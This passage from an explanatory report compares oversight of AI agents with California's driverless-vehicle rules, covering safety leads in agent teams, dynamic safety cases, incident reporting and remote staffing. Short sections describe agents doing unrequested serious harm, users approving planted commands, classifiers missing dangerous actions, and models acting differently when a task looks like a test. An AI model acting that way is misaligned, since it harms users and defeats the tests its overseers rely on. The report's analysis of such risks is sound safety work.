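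The experiments with remedies are stronger evidence, because the researchers changed how the teams worked. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, nor did telling every programmer they were responsible for safety. Naming one programmer as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised the average score by 26 points. Adding a safety document written by the manager raised the gain to 32 points and was the most reliable remedy.

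Shared responsibility had a similar effect on people in a 1968 experiment by Darley and Latané. Participants who heard someone apparently having a seizure were less likely to get help if they believed others could hear it too. The causes may differ, because the bystanders had no assigned jobs, whereas the programming agents were told to complete particular parts of the program, and developers train models to follow instructions closely. Appointing a safety lead may work simply because it makes checking the whole program one agent's task. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Claude models, so other models may respond differently.

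### Safety cases that change

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, call an assurance case a safety case. In 2024, Cârlan and colleagues proposed dynamic safety cases for these models, in which the argument can be revised. The thresholds in this table are invented, but they show how Anthropic's measurements could serve as indicators.

| Claim | Indicator | Revise the case if | Published result |
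|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier stops dangerous actions | Share missed in tests | Above 10% | 11% in the study with testers |
| Users stop dangerous actions | Share of planted commands they approve | Above 50% | 86% |
| Agents rarely do serious harm that nobody requested | Share of flagged auto-mode sessions with such harm | Above 5% | 2.4% |

With these thresholds, the claim about users would fail outright, and a safety case that relied on their approval would need another barrier.

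Developers have adopted parts of the idea. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, note that Anthropic and Google DeepMind include safety cases in their safety policies. Under Google DeepMind's policy, safety cases "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) supports this but calls for more detail on what would make an update necessary. Without a threshold, a developer can always decide that a bad result doesn't require an update.

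Feakins and colleagues also think that most safety cases for frontier AI start too late. Aircraft engines are safe because of decisions made throughout their design, and tests such as bird strikes are only one part of the safety argument. AI safety cases often argue instead that a finished model is safe to release because tests found no serious problem. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, would rather developers focused on collecting evidence than on writing such arguments. Feakins and colleagues reply that making a good safety case involves gathering evidence about risk throughout development.

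### Where the comparison weakens

Agents accumulate experience much faster than cars. By the 3/n rule, a million actions without a disaster would put the upper bound on the disaster rate at three per million actions, and a popular agent may perform that many in a short time. But a leaked file, unlike a crash, may go unnoticed for months, so a clean record is weaker evidence of safety for an agent than for a car.

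The record may also stop being useful when a developer replaces the agent's model. A car's software update may leave its brakes and most of its programs unchanged, but a new model can change every decision an agent makes. In the sepsis task, the gap between teams and single agents ranged from one to 59 points depending on the model, so a figure measured with one model could be badly wrong for another.

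Test results are also harder to interpret for AI agents, because a model may behave differently when details of a task suggest a test. A car's brakes work the same way whether or not an engineer is measuring them. If an agent takes a forbidden action once in 10,000 tasks that look like tests but once in 100 real ones, more tests of the same kind would measure the first rate more precisely without showing that the real rate is 100 times higher.

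Reading a model's written reasoning can help reveal such differences. *AURA-Eval* (2026), for example, adapts Endsley's levels of situation awareness to grade whether an agent identifies a risk in its reasoning before acting. However, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor agents are weakening.

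Limiting an agent's permissions requires less understanding of the model. An agent that cannot delete the backups cannot do so by mistake, whether or not it detects that it is being tested. Such limits also prevent some useful work, so companies will still have to decide which agents to trust with live systems.

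## What monitoring and staffing do laws and standards require?

Companies largely decide for themselves how to monitor AI agents. The law is more specific about driverless vehicles, especially in California, where the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules on 28 April 2026. But even these rules let each company decide how many remote staff it needs.

A law is binding, and an authority can enforce it, for instance by suspending a permit. A standard describes good practice that experts have agreed on, and companies may ignore it unless a law or contract requires it.

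| Text | What it covers | Legal position |
|---|---|---|
| California's rules | Testing and commercial use of vehicles at levels 3 to 5 | Binding, with some duties starting after April 2026 |
| UN regulation on automated driving systems | Approval of vehicles in countries that apply it | Draft until at least the end of January 2027 |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Authorisation and operation of self-driving vehicles | Law since May 2024; the government plans to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027 |
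| EU AI Act | "High-risk" AI, among other things | Law since August 2024; the high-risk duties were originally due in August 2026 and August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| International Maritime Organization's code | Autonomous cargo ships | Voluntary at first; the organisation's timetable has a mandatory version in force from January 2032 |
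| UL 4600 and ISO/TS 5083 | Safety of automated driving | Voluntary standards |

The UN regulation is not yet settled law. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a UN vehicle forum approved it in June, but a notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives governments six months to object. If no more than a fifth of the parties object, the regulation is adopted and takes effect immediately. The forum also approved a companion text, which countries may write into their own law, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

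The EU AI Act affects vehicles mostly indirectly. When the EU writes rules for cars, aircraft and marine equipment, it must take into account the Act's requirements on risk management and human oversight. The Act's duties for high-risk systems apply directly to systems such as safety components in road traffic management.

California's rules may also change. The law firm Covington reports that the state's Teamsters union has vowed legal action and that leading state and federal policymakers have promised to overturn or negate the rules.

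### Monitoring risk in service

California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* sets the rules for commercial service. A company must continuously monitor the status of each driverless vehicle and its communication link, using a redundant network. It must certify that its vehicles cannot drive themselves outside their operational design domain, and describe how the vehicles recognise weather that requires a minimal risk condition.

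A company can meet these duties with yes-or-no checks. The rules set no maximum collision rate and do not require a running estimate of risk. No specific provision requires a car to distinguish light rain from heavy rain if both are within its domain.

The other laws mainly concern changes over months and years. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI to manage risk throughout a system's life and to collect data on its performance after sale. The UN's companion text includes a framework for monitoring and reporting after deployment, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). In Britain, the government itself must monitor how authorised vehicles perform and publish annual reports. The British benchmark is a careful and competent human driver, which is a higher standard than an average one.

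### Reporting events

California requires different reports during testing, under California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, and in commercial service.

| Event | Testing | Commercial service |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | Federal crash report | Federal crash report |
| Immobilised driverless vehicle | Monthly | Quarterly |
| A person takes over after a system failure | Monthly | Quarterly, for level 3 only |
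| Hard braking | Monthly | Only when first applying for a permit |
| Miles driven | Monthly | Quarterly |

The monthly duties begin 120 days after the rules take effect. If the rules take effect on 28 April 2026, the monthly duties begin on 26 August and the first quarterly reports cover July to September. California will continue to require the crash reports even if the federal government stops requiring them.

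A driverless vehicle counts as immobilised if it stops in an active traffic lane, it cannot continue, and a person has to retrieve or drive it. The report on the incident must state how long the vehicle stood there, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or a fire station, and whether other immobilised vehicles from the same company were within 50 metres.

A car that blocks a lane for 40 minutes while waiting for remote advice and then drives on by itself does not seem to meet this definition. If it doesn't, reports on the San Francisco power cut would have included many of the 63 retrievals but not the cars that eventually got an answer. This reading is uncertain because the required contents of a report include a remote assistant's command as one way of clearing the lane.

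Companies testing vehicles previously had to report every disengagement, meaning every time the automation stopped driving, including when a test driver took over as a precaution. According to the California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, the department dropped these reports because they gave no meaningful insight into safety. The industry had argued that other measures were more directly linked to safety. The criticism is fair, since a cautious test driver makes a car look worse, but the new reports require the company to judge whether a malfunction caused the takeover. The old reports were also useful outside the department, for instance in Goodall's estimate of remote staffing.

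Hard braking could give early warning of danger. The rules define it as deceleration of more than 5 m/s² that lasts at least half a second and cuts speed by at least 3 m/s (about 11 km/h). But they count it only on roads with a speed limit of at least 35 mph (56 km/h), which excludes many city streets where cars encounter pedestrians.

Since 1 July 2026, police officers in California have also been able to issue a notice when they see a driverless car break a traffic law. The company must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as a priority. These notices can reveal errors that the car's own software did not detect.

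### Revising the safety argument

Every company that applies for a California permit must describe its safety case, the state's term for an assurance case. The safety case must address 14 areas, by Covington's count. The federal regulator, NHTSA, has only encouraged voluntary self-assessments, which it neither approves nor comments on.

The DMV accepts that companies must keep refining a safety case throughout a system's life. It proposed that they submit a modified version within ten business days of any material change, but withdrew the proposal after commenters objected that "material" was unclear and that reporting every change could be a burden.

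A company in commercial service now has to submit a new description only when it applies to change its permit or when the department asks for one. Seven kinds of change require an application, including a new area, a new vehicle model and an increase of more than 15 mph in top speed. Software updates are not on the list, and commercial permits do not expire. So an update like the one that led Waymo's cars to pass stopped school buses would not by itself require a new submission.

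UL 4600 calls for companies to attach safety performance indicators to the claims in a safety case and to revise the case based on the results. ISO/TS 5083, a technical specification published in 2025, gives guidance on designing and testing automated driving at levels 3 and 4 and on keeping it safe after deployment. Neither document specifies an acceptable crash rate or how many remote staff are needed.

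California does not require companies to follow either one. The DMV argues that no single standard covers the safety of automated driving, so it asks companies to explain which standards and methods they used. This lets companies adopt better methods as they appear, but it also lets them choose indicators that will rarely cross their thresholds. The UN regulation likewise relies on a safety case and a safety management system, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

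### Qualifying and training staff

California's requirements for remote staff appear in the testing rules but also apply to commercial service. They are much stricter for people who drive a vehicle remotely than for those who advise it.

| | Remote driver | Remote assistant |
|---|---|---|
| State permit | Required | Not required |
| Driving licence | Valid for the past three years | Valid now |
| Driving record | At most one violation point, no at-fault crash with injuries, no drink-driving conviction in ten years | No requirement |
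| Training | Training and assessment for each type of task | Training and assessment for each type of request |
| Fatigue | Company must describe how it assesses and reduces the risk | No requirement |

The DMV first proposed permits for assistants too, and SFMTA, San Francisco's transport agency, supported this. The DMV dropped the idea because assistants do not drive and often change jobs. But an assistant's mistake can also endanger people, as when one gave a wrong answer about a school bus in Austin. California requires companies to assess whether staff are ready for such questions but sets no pass mark or maximum error rate.

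The rules do not specify where an assistant's licence must come from, so they appear to allow Waymo's practice of employing people in the Philippines with local licences. An earlier draft would have required all remote staff to work in California. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2024), which represents carmakers, opposed this requirement because it saw no safety benefit, and the adopted rules omit it.

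Other laws are less specific. The EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk AI to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. In its work on a code for autonomous ships, the International Maritime Organization assumes that every ship has a human master, who may be ashore.

### Keeping enough capacity for emergencies

California's rules set no staffing ratio. A company only has to describe how it assigns requests for help and how it decides how many agents it needs at a given time. An earlier draft would have required companies to assess a maximum number of vehicles as part of the rules on remote staff, according to the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking.

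The state instead sets deadlines for responding to emergency officials. Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements* confirms that these provisions took effect on 1 July 2026. They apply to driverless vehicles weighing up to 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes). Remote staff must answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds, know the vehicle's situation and be able to immobilise it or have it moved. During the San Francisco power cut, one response took almost an hour.

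The 30-second deadline indirectly requires some spare capacity. Suppose three people answer the emergency line and each call takes five minutes. If five fire crews call within the same minute, two will wait several minutes. No similar deadline applies when a car signals for help, so a company could answer every fire crew promptly and still leave hundreds of cars waiting.

Officials can also close an area to driverless vehicles by sending the company a message. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The deadline applies only to giving this instruction, and a car waiting for help may be unable to leave. In the hypothetical power cut with 1,000 cars and 12 agents, about 130 cars would already be held up after two minutes.

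The DMV can restrict a company's fleet size, area, hours or weather conditions, or require a person in each vehicle. It must normally give 30 days' notice, but it can act immediately if there is an imminent hazard, meaning a substantial likelihood of severe injury or of making one worse. Traffic jams alone might not qualify, though delayed ambulances could. Because a backlog can form within minutes, these restrictions are better suited to correcting a weakness after an emergency than to managing the emergency itself. No particular staffing level or waiting time triggers them.

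### The dispute over disclosure

Seven companies withheld their intervention rates from Senator Markey's office, and Waymo withheld its staff numbers from San Francisco officials. Critics want these figures published.

Companies have opposed related disclosures. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation raised the issue of confidential business information in its comments on safety cases. The industry also opposed disengagement reports, arguing that they mix routine events with dangerous ones.

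The second argument also applies to intervention rates. Suppose one company's cars send ten requests for help in 100 hours, nine to confirm a correct decision and one because a car is stuck, while another company's cars send two, both because a car is stuck. The first company has five times the intervention rate but half as many stuck cars. Publishing the rates by type of request would solve most of this problem. Confidentiality is a stronger objection to publishing staff numbers, since competitors could use them to estimate costs.

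California's DMV receives some of the disputed information. A safety case for driverless vehicles must cover response times for remote assistance and the average and maximum transmission delays. Aurora and Tesla, which gave Markey's office no figures for delay, would have to supply them to obtain a driverless permit. But the DMV says exemptions from public records law protect confidential business information, so the public may never see the figures. The rules do not require companies to report how often staff intervene.

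SFMTA asked for monthly reports on how many emergency calls companies answer within 30 seconds, one minute and two minutes. The adopted rules do not require these reports, so companies certify that they have enough staff to meet the deadline but do not regularly report whether they meet it. Similar figures for requests from the cars themselves would show whether a centre has enough capacity without revealing how many people work there.

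A monthly total could still hide long waits on a single day. The invented fleet of 1,000 cars makes about 360,000 requests a month. If 1,000 requests went unanswered for more than half an hour during a power cut, the company could still report that it answered 99.7% of the month's requests within half an hour. The reports would therefore need to include figures for the worst hour as well as the monthly total.
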